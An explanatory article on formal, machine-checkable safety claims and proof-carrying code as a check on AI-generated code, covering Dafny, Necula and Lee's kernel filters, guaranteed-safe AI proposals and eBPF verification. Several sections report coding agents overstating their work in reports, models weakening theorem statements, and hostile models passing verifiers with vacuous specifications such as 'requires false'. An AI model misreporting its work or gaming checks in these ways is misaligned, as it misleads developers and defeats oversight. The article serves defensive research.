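# Machine-checkable safety claims attached to AI-generated code

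## What a checkable claim is and how a proof can travel with code

A machine-checkable safety claim is a statement about what a program will or will not do, written in a formal language so that a separate program can accept or reject it. Examples are "this function opens no file outside this folder" and "this loop takes at most n² steps." The techniques come from program verification, which began in the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out how to reason about programs by attaching logical formulas to them. AI coding agents have given the field a new use, because an agent may edit files and run commands for long stretches, and the person who asked for the work often reads only the agent's own account of it.

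Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that returns item number i of an array, or the last item when i is too large. The model answers with five lines in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Pick(a: array<int>, i: int) returns (x: int)
  requires 0 < a.Length && 0 <= i
  ensures  i < a.Length ==> x == a[i]
{ var k := if i < a.Length then i else a.Length - 1;
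  x := a[k]; }
```

Lines two and three are annotations, which produce no machine instructions. Without them, this is the kind of code that models ordinarily deliver, usually with some assurance attached. Here the model might add the comment "Safe: never reads outside the array". It might also report that in a test on the array 10, 20, 30, `Pick` returned 20 for i = 1 (Dafny counts from zero) and 30 for i = 7.

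The comment doesn't rule anything out, and without the annotations it is also false. When i = −1, the body sets k to −1, and the same lines in C would read whatever is in memory just before the array.

Unbacked statements of this sort are wrong too often to rely on. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real development sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Agents usually overstate what their work achieved, and outright invention seems to be rarer. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested fourteen agent configurations in eighteen short runs each. Most of them never claimed that a test had passed without running it, and never failed to disclose a destructive command. In one case of overstatement described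 by Yang and colleagues, an agent added code to set up a database and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every SQL statement because each one began with a comment. Asking a model to review the code is of limited help. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, showed ten models finished implementations, half of them wrong, and the models' verdicts were right 53% of the time. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a better result, in which models recognised 70 of 89 pieces of their own code as vulnerable after an automatic solver had proved them so. But the sample contained no safe code, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, studied small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and looked at functions whose accompanying reasoning mentioned a check. In half or more of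 those functions, a coarse pattern search found no check in the code.

The test is better than the comment because it rules out a wrong answer for i = 1 and i = 7 on one particular array. But the inputs that matter are the ones nobody tried, and an agent that forgot about negative numbers in its code is likely to forget them in its tests too. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend the same code over several stages, hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's own last test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed, so the agent's own test was a very weak signal of whether the hidden tests would pass. Tests written by someone else are better evidence, but they too cover only what their author thought of. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that 29.2% of the functionally correct samples from four open-weight models still failed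 a security check.

If Dafny accepts the five lines with their annotations, then no call with a non-empty array and a non-negative i reads outside the array, whatever the array's length or the value of i. This guarantee covers infinitely many runs, and nobody has to run the code to establish it.

### From annotations to a formula

A safety property states that a specified bad event never happens in any run of the program. Staying inside the array is a safety property, and so is a limit of n² steps on running time, where the bad event is taking step n² + 1. "The program eventually answers" is not a safety property, because no finite part of a run could show a violation.

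A specification is a formal statement of what must be proved about the code. In `Pick` it has two written parts. The precondition, after `requires`, must hold when a caller invokes the function. The postcondition, after `ensures`, must then hold when the function returns. Dafny also automatically requires every array access to stay in bounds.

From the code and the specification together, the verifier computes a verification condition, which is a formula whose truth implies the claim. For `Pick`, with n for the length of the array, it comes to this:

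> For every a, n and i, let k be i when i < n, and n − 1 otherwise. If 0 < n and 0 ≤ i, then 0 ≤ k < n. If also i < n, then a[k] = a[i].

The formula now contains only elementary arithmetic. When i < n, k is i, and both parts follow immediately. When i ≥ n, k is n − 1, which is at least 0 because n is at least 1. Without `0 <= i` in the precondition, the formula is false when n = 3 and i = −1, so Dafny rejects the function. The developer can then restore the condition, which requires every caller to satisfy it, or have the model repair the function body.

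A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a claim by examining a certificate, which is either the proof itself or annotations from which the checker can rebuild a proof. Dafny works from annotations and uses an automatic solver to help search for the proof each time. Lean and Rocq, two proof assistants, take a proof with every step written out and check it with a small core program called the kernel. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. A sound checker may still reject true claims, and Dafny rejects some correct code until somebody adds a hint.

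The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted certificate to mean what it should. For `Pick`, that includes the Dafny verifier and its solver, the compiler that turns the five lines into executable code, and the hardware. It also includes the specification, which is easy to forget. The postcondition of `Pick` doesn't specify what to return when i is too large, so a body that returned 0 in that case would pass the same check, although the developer asked for the last item.

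### Proof-carrying code

With `Pick`, the developer runs the verifier on source code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, by George Necula and Peter Lee (1996), addresses a harder case. An operating-system kernel receives machine code from an untrusted application and must decide whether to run it inside the kernel's own memory, where a stray write could corrupt the whole system. The paper's solution is called proof-carrying code. The application (the producer) supplies a certificate with the code, which the kernel (the consumer) checks before running anything.

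The consumer first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a procedure for computing verification conditions, a set of proof rules, and a precondition that describes how the kernel will call the code (a postcondition is optional). It defines safety in terms of an idealised processor that behaves like the real one, a DEC Alpha, except that it checks every memory access. rd(a) must hold before the processor reads address a, and wr(a) must hold before it writes there. If a check fails, the processor gets stuck, and a program is safe if this never happens. The real Alpha performs no such checks. The proof shows that they would all succeed, so the Alpha can run the program safely without them.

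Necula and Lee illustrate this with a table in the kernel. Each entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. An application may read both words of its own entry, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel promises to put the address of the right entry into register r0 before it calls the application's code. Leaving aside a technical condition on the size of r0, the precondition is:

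> rd(r0), and rd(r0 + 8), and if the word at r0 is not 0, then wr(r0 + 8).

The producer now writes its program, seven instructions long. They load the data word, load the tag, add 1 to the data, skip the next instruction if the tag is zero, and otherwise write the result back. To get the verification condition, the producer applies the published procedure, which works backwards from the last instruction. A store contributes a wr for its address and a load contributes an rd. A conditional branch places what follows it under a condition, and arithmetic instructions only substitute one expression for another. The outcome is a statement about all values of r0 and all contents of memory:

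> If the precondition holds, then rd(r0 + 8) and rd(r0 + 8 − 8) hold, and if the word at r0 + 8 − 8 is not 0, then wr(r0 + 8) holds.

The "+ 8 − 8" appears because the program reaches the tag indirectly, through a second register, as hand-optimised code often does. The proof then needs only the fact that r0 + 8 − 8 = r0. Because the machine's numbers wrap around at 2⁶⁴, this holds only when r0 is a legitimate register value, and the policy has a proof rule for this case. Necula and Lee's theorem prover found the whole proof automatically. The code, the proof and a table for decoding the proof took up 340 bytes in total.

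On receipt, the consumer extracts the code, recomputes the verification condition with its own copy of the procedure, and checks that the enclosed proof proves that formula. If the kernel relied on the producer to supply the formula, a producer could send dangerous code with a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 1 = 1. The check took 1.4 milliseconds for this example, and the kernel can then run the code any number of times at full speed.

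Necula and Lee's safety theorem justifies the procedure. If the verification condition has a proof and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, at every point the program either has finished with the postcondition true or can take another step. It never gets stuck, so it never makes a forbidden access.

### What happens when somebody tampers

Proof-carrying code uses no cryptography, and it neither provides nor requires information about who sent the code. A digital signature would identify the sender, but people can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

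Suppose an attacker deletes the branch that skips the store from the seven instructions. When the kernel recomputes the formula, the result contains wr(r0 + 8) with no condition about the tag. The precondition does not imply wr(r0 + 8) without that condition, so the old proof does not prove the new formula, and the attacker cannot construct a proof that does. Altering only the proof also fails, because the result is either invalid or a proof of some other formula.

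Now suppose the attacker changes the instruction that adds 1 so that it adds 2. The verification condition depends on which addresses the program accesses, not on the number it writes there, so the condition stays the same, the old proof is still valid, and the kernel runs the code. The table then holds a wrong number, but under the policy the altered program is as safe as the original. Necula and Lee guarantee that tampered code either fails the check or still satisfies the policy. A consumer who also cares about the number has to specify it in the postcondition.

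### Why proofs are hard to find and cheap to check

The verification conditions are formulas of first-order logic with machine arithmetic, and no algorithm can decide for every such formula whether it has a proof. A prover therefore has to search for one, and the search may never end. Checking a finished proof requires no search, because each step names the rule it uses and the checker only confirms that the rule applies there. Necula and Lee encoded proofs so that checking one amounts to type-checking an expression in a small formal language, the Edinburgh Logical Framework. Their checker took up about five pages of C, and they remark that anyone who distrusted it could write another.

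Loops make proofs harder to find, because proving something about a loop requires an invariant, a statement that is true on every iteration, and their prover could not invent invariants. They wrote the invariant by hand for a 39-instruction routine that computes a network checksum, and shipped it with the code. The checker then needed 3.6 milliseconds. A producer who cannot find a proof can instead insert a run-time check, such as a bounds test before an array access, so that the difficult fact becomes trivially true at that point. This makes the proof easier but slows the program a little.

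Checking is fast only if proofs are short. In principle, a proof can grow exponentially with the size of the program, especially where many conditionals follow one another without a loop between them. Necula and Lee did not encounter this problem, but they suspected this was because they wrote their programs by hand and people avoid writing code like that.

This division of labour also keeps the trusted base small. The proof is about the machine code itself, so the consumer doesn't have to trust the compiler or the theorem prover. A bug in either can at worst produce a package that the kernel rejects. The consumer does have to trust the checker, the procedure that computes verification conditions, the proof rules, the description of the processor and the hardware. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula set out the formal rules for programs with loop invariants, proved them sound, and applied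 the scheme to a different policy, under which hand-written assembly code must respect the way a compiler for the language ML lays out its data. He admits that he chose the arithmetic rules "a bit haphazardly", adding new ones as he needed them. A single false rule could let a false claim through, and failures in the trusted base are a practical concern as well as a theoretical one.

### The packet-filter experiment

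Necula and Lee's main experiment used packet filters, small functions that decide whether each packet arriving from the network should go to an application. Filters run constantly inside the kernel, so both safety and speed matter. Under the policy, a filter could read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and could write only to the scratch area. It could branch only forwards, which guaranteed that it would terminate, and it had to leave certain registers alone. Necula and Lee wrote and hand-tuned four filters in assembly language.

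| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times the size of the code. Finding one took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no help, thousands of times longer than checking it. Its makers called the prover "admittedly a toy", and at first it got stuck until a programmer added simple facts of arithmetic.

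Necula and Lee compared the speed of their proof-carrying filters with three established ways of making a filter safe, using a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network and a 175-megahertz workstation. The BSD Packet Filter, which interprets each filter one instruction at a time and checks every access as it happens, was about ten times slower than proof-carrying code. Filters written in the safe subset of Modula-3, where the compiler inserts the checks, took about twice as long as the proof-carrying filters, according to Necula's later summary. Software Fault Isolation, which adds checks to the machine code itself, came closest, but the proof-carrying filters were still about 25% faster. The last comparison is not exactly like for like, because Necula and Lee made fault isolation workable by letting those filters access the whole 2,048-byte block around a packet, a looser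 policy than the one the proofs enforced.

The one-time proof check takes time, which offsets some of these gains. For the TCP filter, the faster execution had made up that time after 1,200 packets compared with the BSD filter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried roughly 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took under half a minute.

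The conditions of the experiment favoured the method. The four filters had no loops, experts wrote them, and the postcondition was simply "true", so a filter that accepted the wrong packets would have passed the check as easily as a correct one. The kernel could rely only on memory safety and termination. Necula and Lee considered automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. But the scheme does not depend on who or what generates the proof, and in proof-carrying code completions, a recent descendant, the producer is a language model.

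## Deciding who states the claim, who proves it and who checks it

A language model that produces code can also search for the proof, write the specification and, if nobody prevents it, write the checker. In Necula and Lee's scheme, the producer didn't choose the safety policy, because the kernel's designers published it before any application sent code. AI-generated code has no such convention yet. Most proposals allow an untrusted party to do the proving and require a trustworthy checker for whoever relies on the result, but they differ on who should state the claim.

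Who states the claim matters even when the checker is perfect, because a model that can edit the claim can deliver a valid proof of less than the user asked for. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days, when a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. The essay says users should ideally have to trust only the specification and the proof checker, but it warns that models can "silently weaken theorem statements" to make them easier to prove.

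### Proofs from systems that nobody understands

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want a design that would work even against a hostile AI system more intelligent than people. They rely on the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement in a sound logic. The proof checker can also be tiny, like a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. People could therefore demand a proof for every program or action that a system proposes, without understanding the system or trusting its motives.

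They divide producing proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that it does. People write the specification, with AI helping them notice missing requirements, and AI may do the other three steps. AI may not write the checker either. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) later called this approach "vericoding": a person writes the formal specification, a model returns code and a proof, and the person runs a small checker.

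The 2023 proposal extends beyond a developer's workflow to a global industry standard, under which chips and operating systems would run only code that came with a proof of compliance with specifications matched to the risk. To stop a terrorist group from making a virus, for instance, design software would not release designs without a safety proof, data-centre chips would reject uncertified AI programs, and DNA synthesis machines would not start without a proof of their own. The trusted base would then include the chips, their tamper sensors, and the people who write the specifications and the rules for changing them, but not the AI system.

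Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that there is no alternative to proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from them. They infer that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find. This is right in principle for a finite machine, because checking every state would amount to a proof. But that proof may be too long for anybody to write down, and it applies to the formal description of the machine, which may not match the physical machine.

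### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes that formal description a separate component. In the paper, a "guaranteed safe" system relies on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally after collective deliberation about how much risk society will accept. The verifier provides a guarantee, either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The paper uses "safety" more broadly than program verification does, for any of the most important requirements on a system.

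Without a world model, a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs, while people usually care about outcomes. A world model lets the verifier reason about outcomes, but errors in the model weaken the guarantee. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a system proved safe for n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is only about 37%.

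The components are much smaller for code. In one of their examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to behave like the C program and to be free of certain listed kinds of vulnerability. The world model consists of preconditions on the inputs and a threat model, which states what an attacker can and cannot do. For the function `Pick`, the world model is just the `requires` line and the assumption that the compiler and hardware follow Dafny's rules. Equivalence to an existing program is a convenient specification because nobody has to write a new one, but it requires the Rust program to reproduce any bug in the C program that isn't on the list.

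Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything humans might want, in all contexts). Hand-written specifications of limited properties are at level 3, so a claim such as "this function opens no file outside this folder" belongs there. They grade verifiers separately, from 0 to 10, so replacing ad hoc testing (level 1) with formal proof (level 9) leaves the claim's specification at level 3.

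### Claims from an authority or a contract

In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) have a public body state the claim. In their scheme, called proof-carrying output, a named authority publishes a predicate φ, a yes-or-no condition that a program can always evaluate. The predicate takes signed inputs x and an AI system's output y, and calling the pair (x, y) φ-compliant means only that φ(x, y) = 1. In a tax calculation, one of their case studies, x could be a signed salary statement and y the tax due, and φ(x, y) would equal 1 exactly when y follows from x under the published rules.

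The AI system returns y with a proof, and an independent validator checks it. Before acting on the answer, the person or company using it records a cryptographic commitment to the query, specification, output, proof, validator version and time in a ledger that allows no deletions. Nobody can later substitute another answer or deny having relied on this one, and the proof can stay private until an audit. Each proof covers one answer, whereas Dafny's result for `Pick` covers every run of a program. Avni and colleagues place the correctness of φ and the authenticity of the inputs outside their scope. If the salary statement is wrong, the tax bill will be wrong even though it satisfies φ.

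Two parties can also agree on the claim. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent. The contract between the family and the agency caps spending at 2,000 euros including fees, lets the passport go only to the consulate, and permits only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Every tool call must carry a Lean proof that it respects the contract. A program called the Airlock works out the statement to be proved, checks the proof, and only then makes the call.

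In one episode the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, so the statement is false and no proof exists. The Airlock blocks the booking without needing to detect the motive, and it would do the same if a malicious email had caused the agent to attempt the booking. The family and the agency no longer need to trust each other or the agent, but both must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the formal descriptions of what each tool does. They must also agree to treat the verdicts of the rater, an AI model with a fixed prompt, as true. The Airlock verifies only that the recorded rating is at least 7, so it could still allow a booking at a bad hotel.

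### Agents that exchange code

AI agents that sell each other software may have no shared authority or contract. Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on proof assistants, considers this situation in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*. An agent would improve much faster by copying a new skill from another agent than by learning it, but the seller might be malicious, hacked or careless.

Chlipala illustrates the limits of digital signatures with the event-stream incident, in which a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and added a vulnerability that activated only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. A signature would not have exposed the problem, because the code did come from the package's maintainer. Sandboxes protect the buyer better, but they slow every run, typically don't stop a program from leaking secrets through its timing, and often can only halt a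 program that misbehaves, which is a problem if the buyer depends on it. Chlipala proposes that the seller supply a proof instead, because the author of a library knows best why it works.

Chlipala distinguishes three styles of specification. Functional correctness defines exactly what a library computes, isolation keeps it from interfering with other components, and side-channel security prevents leaks through timing or electromagnetic emissions. The styles suit different authors. A buyer can write one isolation policy and apply it to every library it receives, but functional correctness needs a new specification for each library. If the seller writes that specification, the buyer has to read it as carefully as a contract.

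### Letting the model choose

All these schemes need somebody to write formal logic, and most people who ask a model for code can't or won't. *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model propose the claims, then checks as many as it can. From a task description in English, GPT-5.1 lists properties the program should have, writes the program in C, and inserts assertions, which are conditions that should hold whenever execution reaches a given line. Bounded model checkers then look for a counterexample by examining every possible run up to a fixed number of loop iterations, here five.

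If the tools can't confirm an assertion on its own within 60 seconds, they try again while assuming that all the earlier assertions hold. If this succeeds, Viverra marks the assertion as conditional. The developer then receives the program with the confirmed assertions as comments in plain English, each with its bound.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 17 tasks, from bubble sort to a Sudoku program. Of 514 assertions, the tools confirmed 474 outright and another 5 conditionally. Of the 35 failures, 14 came from one task, addition in different number bases, where the program was correct but the tools had modelled some C operators too coarsely. Checking took 2.4 seconds for the quickest task and almost 35 minutes for Sudoku.

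The number of confirmed assertions doesn't measure how much they rule out. For bubble sort, one property the model wrote in English is that the reported number of swaps equals the number actually made. The matching assertion compares two variables immediately after the program has copied one into the other, so it would hold even if the program had counted the swaps wrongly.

What the developer learns from the check also depends on the model in two other ways. First, the model rewrites the program with smaller limits to keep every loop within five iterations, and the tools check that reduced version. The task allows arrays of up to 100 numbers. Suppose the program kept its swap count in a single byte, which overflows after 255. Sorting 100 numbers can take 4,950 swaps, but sorting five takes at most 10, so the check would miss the overflow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a property can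 hold for the reduced program and fail for the delivered one. Second, the model translates the assertion into the English comment that the developer reads, and nothing checks that translation.

To find out whether the comments help, Wu and colleagues collected 400 task completions from crowdworkers with a background in information technology. For each of ten multiple-choice questions about the programs, some people saw the version with comments and others saw the one without. Accuracy was higher with the comments on eight questions. On a question about the order in which a program prints the members of a group, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%, although readers took longer (96 seconds against 82). But Wu and colleagues based each question on an assertion whose translation appeared in the comments, so the result mainly shows that people read and use comments. They did not test whether readers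 became better at finding bugs, or too trusting of the parts that no comment covered.

The model can choose the claim in schemes with full proofs as well. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), the user gives requirements in ordinary language, and AI agents write the implementation, the specification and a Rocq proof. The proof removes the five-iteration limit, but the user still has to find out what it proves.

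### What a bad producer can get accepted

`Pick` makes the choices easy to compare. The developer wanted item i of an array, or the last item when i is too large.

| Who states the claim | What the checker enforces | Wrong code that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The consumer, once for all programs | No access outside the array, for any non-empty array and any i ≥ 0 | Always return the first item |
| The user, for this task | The same, and the result is item i whenever i is in range | Return 0 when i is too large |
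| The model | Whatever the model wrote, such as no access outside the array provided that i is in range | Return item i without looking at i first, which fails when i is too large |

With a fixed policy, the producer cannot change the claim. A careless producer can still deliver useless code, and an adversarial one will look for harms the policy doesn't cover. Koomullil (2026) measured such gaps in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, using a small file-system experiment in which a Lean-checked program decided which of an agent's proposed actions to allow. The program blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and it blocked no harmless ones. The remaining unsafe actions got through because the policy lacked the conditions needed to block them. Policy writers can use the log to identify those conditions. Any condition they add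 then applies to every later producer, which is the main advantage of writing the policy once.

A claim written for each task can express what this user wants from this program, but the user has to get it right every time. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) calls a specification faithful if it accepts exactly the behaviour that the informal description allows, and argues that writing faithful specifications becomes the bottleneck as agents get better at code and proofs. The version of `Pick` that returns 0 satisfies an unfaithful specification. A careless model might write it because it is the easiest code that passes, and a hostile model might write it to do damage. *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that many people who program by describing what they want have become passive consumers of code. They need specifications more than earlier programmers did, and are probably less able to write them.

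An adversarial model needs hardly any skill to defeat verification if it also chooses the claim. If it writes the precondition `requires false`, Dafny accepts any function body, because the claim then covers no calls. A caller that Dafny also verifies could never use such a function, but a caller in another language could, and the caller's author might see only that verification succeeded. *P³* (2026) uses the term "misplaced trust" for the general danger that the verifier accepts code against a vacuous or incomplete specification and the user concludes that the code does what they intended.

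Asking the user to approve each claim is probably a weak safeguard. According to *L3M* (2026), users approve about 93% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of those requests may well be harmless, but a person who says yes that often is unlikely to notice one weakened postcondition. It seems better for the consumer to set the few claims that must hold for every program, keep them where the model can't edit them, and let the checker derive the statement to be proved, as Necula and Lee's kernel and the Airlock both do. The model can propose further claims about the particular task. These may help a reader understand the code, but the consumer shouldn't grant the program extra permissions because of them.

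### Harms that are hard to state

Any division of labour needs a claim that somebody can write down. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this isn't possible for the most feared harms. Proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the world would also need an accurate model of the relevant part of it and complete data about its present state. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes. For misinformation, it isn't even clear whose mind one would have to model. He doesn't expect AI to remove these obstacles in time, because it helps much more with finding proofs than with modelling and specification. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification but thinks many papers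 substantially over-claim.

Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the guaranteed-safe approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, since a specification can itself contain probabilities. That makes the goal more modest, but bounding the probability of harm still requires a definition of harm and a model that predicts it. Another commenter objected that Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version of the proposals, which are for narrower things such as synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues do make this narrower proposal, but they also propose a system that would bound a sequence's "risk of harmful applications", using the relationship between molecular structure and disease as its world model. Dickson's objection is strong against that second proposal.

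The objection has much less force against claims about code. The claim "This function opens no file outside this folder" requires an accurate account of how programs open files, but no definition of harm or model of a human body. Dickson himself thinks code verification is worthwhile. His example is the Perseverance lander, whose engineers used a formal tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the onboard software. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the tool did nothing about the other 80%. He also asks how anyone could know that the DNA machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. With proof-carrying code, the consumer knows which program the proof describes because it checks the same bytes it will run, but it must still trust the hardware.

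Some claims that look narrow still depend on facts outside the program. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a stolen password is a valid credential, so a login program that meets this specification will let in a thief who uses one.

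## Choosing a claim that can be checked, and choosing between proof, sandbox and test

A consumer who sets its own claims needs ones that a checker can settle. This is difficult for claims about behaviour, because Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. An algorithm can easily find out whether a program contains the word `open`, but no algorithm can find out for every program whether it ever opens a file outside a given folder.

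If we take any program P that only computes and add a last line that opens a forbidden file, the new program violates the claim exactly when P finishes. An algorithm that always judged the claim correctly could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can stop with the right answer for every program. A sound checker is still possible if it rejects whatever it can't settle, and a producer can write code whose safety is easy to prove. In the example, the producer could drop the last line, or compare the path with the permitted folder before opening anything. A consumer only needs a verdict on the program it has received, and a model whose code fails the check can write simpler code.

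Putting a number in the claim can also make it easier to check. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) points out that "finishes within 100 steps" is decidable. A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so a checker could try every input of that length. If the symbols are bytes, there are 256¹⁰⁰ such inputs, so in practice the checker would still need a proof. "Eventually finishes" is undecidable, but a checker that accepts only programs that finish within 100 steps is also sound for that claim, although it rejects programs that finish later.

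### The cost of rejecting safe code

Such rejections can cause a lot of trouble, as the Linux kernel's checker for eBPF programs shows. These small programs run inside the kernel, like Necula and Lee's packet filters, but their producers supply no proof. The checker tries to establish safety by itself, following every path through the code. To keep this feasible, it rejects programs with unbounded loops and programs of more than a million instructions, or 4,096 if the user loading them has no special privileges, according to *SafeBPF* (2024).

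*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports 72 changes in popular eBPF projects that developers made only because the checker rejected a safe program. In 27 cases, the developers split up or simplified a program that exceeded the checker's limits. In 22 others, they rearranged the source so that the compiler would produce instructions the checker could follow. The design of BMC, a cache inside the kernel, needed only two programs, but its developers ended up with seven.

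Most programs that the eBPF verifier rejects probably have a real bug. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections and found a real bug in the program in 191 of them. In the other 44 (19%), the source code was correct and the problem was in the compiler, the set-up or the verifier. The cases came from forum questions, bug reports, past fixes and the kernel's own tests, so these proportions could be quite different among all rejections.

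A model can write plainer code only if it can identify what went wrong. The eBPF error message identifies the instruction where checking stopped, but the checker has usually lost track of the necessary fact (for instance, that a pointer stays inside the packet) earlier in the program. Zheng and colleagues tested models on 75 repair tasks. With the checker's raw log, GLM 5.2 repaired 28 programs at the first attempt and Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22. When a tool replaced the log with an explanation of where the fact was lost, each repaired 38. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, but the comparison suggests that a consumer should consider a checker's error messages as well as its soundness.

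### What each kind of claim requires

| Claim | Formal statement | Typical checker | Annotation needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | In every run, each access falls inside memory the program may use at that moment | Compiler for safe Rust, eBPF checker, Dafny | Little in Rust; bounds and loop invariants in Dafny | Wrong results; crashes, since Rust halts on a bad array index |
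| Absence of crashes | No run reaches a failed assertion, a division by zero or another listed error | Dafny, bounded model checkers | Preconditions and loop invariants; little for bounded checks | Wrong results, errors not on the list |
| File and network access | In every run, each opened path is in set A and each contacted host is in set H | Type checker or proof assistant | Light, if all access goes through a few known functions | What the program does with files and hosts it may use |
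| Information flow | Any two runs with equal public inputs have equal public outputs | Special type checker, or a verifier applied to two copies of the program | Labels on secret data, sometimes invariants that relate two runs | Leaks through timing, unless the outputs include time |
| Termination | For every input x there is an n such that the run on x ends within n steps | Dafny, Lean, Rocq | A quantity that shrinks with each iteration, often found automatically | How long the run takes |
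| Step or memory bound | For every input x, steps(x) ≤ f(size of x), and likewise for memory | Verifier with a step counter, resource-analysis tool | The bound and invariants about the counter | Seconds on a real machine |
| Functional correctness | For every x, if pre(x) holds, then post(x, result) holds | Dafny, Lean, Rocq | The most: a full specification, invariants and often auxiliary lemmas | Whether the specification matches what the user wanted |

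The "few known functions" in the third row are an effectful interface, a fixed set of functions that a program must call to use files, the network or other outside resources. Without one, a checker would have to recognise every instruction sequence that might access a file. The next section gives a full example of this kind of claim, and the section after it gives one for step bounds.

Of the two claims about running time, termination and a step bound, only the step bound is a safety property. Schneider (2000) makes the same distinction for access to a shared resource in *Enforceable Security Policies*, where a fixed limit on waiting time is a safety property but a guarantee that nobody waits forever is not. A consumer who needs an answer by a deadline should ask for the bound, because a program can terminate and still take too long. A termination proof is usually easier, though, and is reasonable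 to request first.

### Why information flow compares two runs

Suppose a program reads a patient's record and then sends the number 0 to a public website. Nobody can tell from this run alone whether the program leaked anything. If it always sends 0, it leaked nothing, but if it sends 1 for patients with a certain disease, the 0 reveals that this patient doesn't have the disease.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use that name for claims about the whole set of a program's runs. Their example of an ordinary claim is that the system never writes to the network after reading a file:

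> For every run t, there are no steps i < j such that t reads a file at step i and writes to the network at step j.

A simple form of the information-flow claim, known as noninterference, needs a second run:

> For all runs t and t′, if t and t′ have the same public inputs, then t and t′ have the same public outputs.

One bad run is enough to refute the first claim, but refuting noninterference takes two runs, as *Hypercontracts* (2021) explains. A prover therefore has to reason about pairs of runs, and most verifiers handle only one run at a time. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) describes a workaround called self-composition, which combines the program C with a copy C′, in which every variable is renamed, to make a single program that runs C and then C′. Noninterference becomes an ordinary precondition and postcondition: if the public variables of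 C equal their copies in C′ at the start, they are equal at the end.

If C is `out := secret mod 2`, the verifier has to prove that secret mod 2 = secret′ mod 2 for two unrelated secrets. This equality doesn't always hold, so the verifier rejects the program. If C always sets `out` to 1, the proof is immediate. Loops make the proof difficult because the verifier needs invariants precise enough to relate a loop in C to its copy in C′, which starts only after C has finished.

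Claims that relate several runs are also harder to monitor. Standard run-time verification can't express them, so Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018) had to design special algorithms in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter claim about a single run, such as the ban on network writes after a file read. But that ban also stops a program that reads its settings file and then requests a weather forecast.

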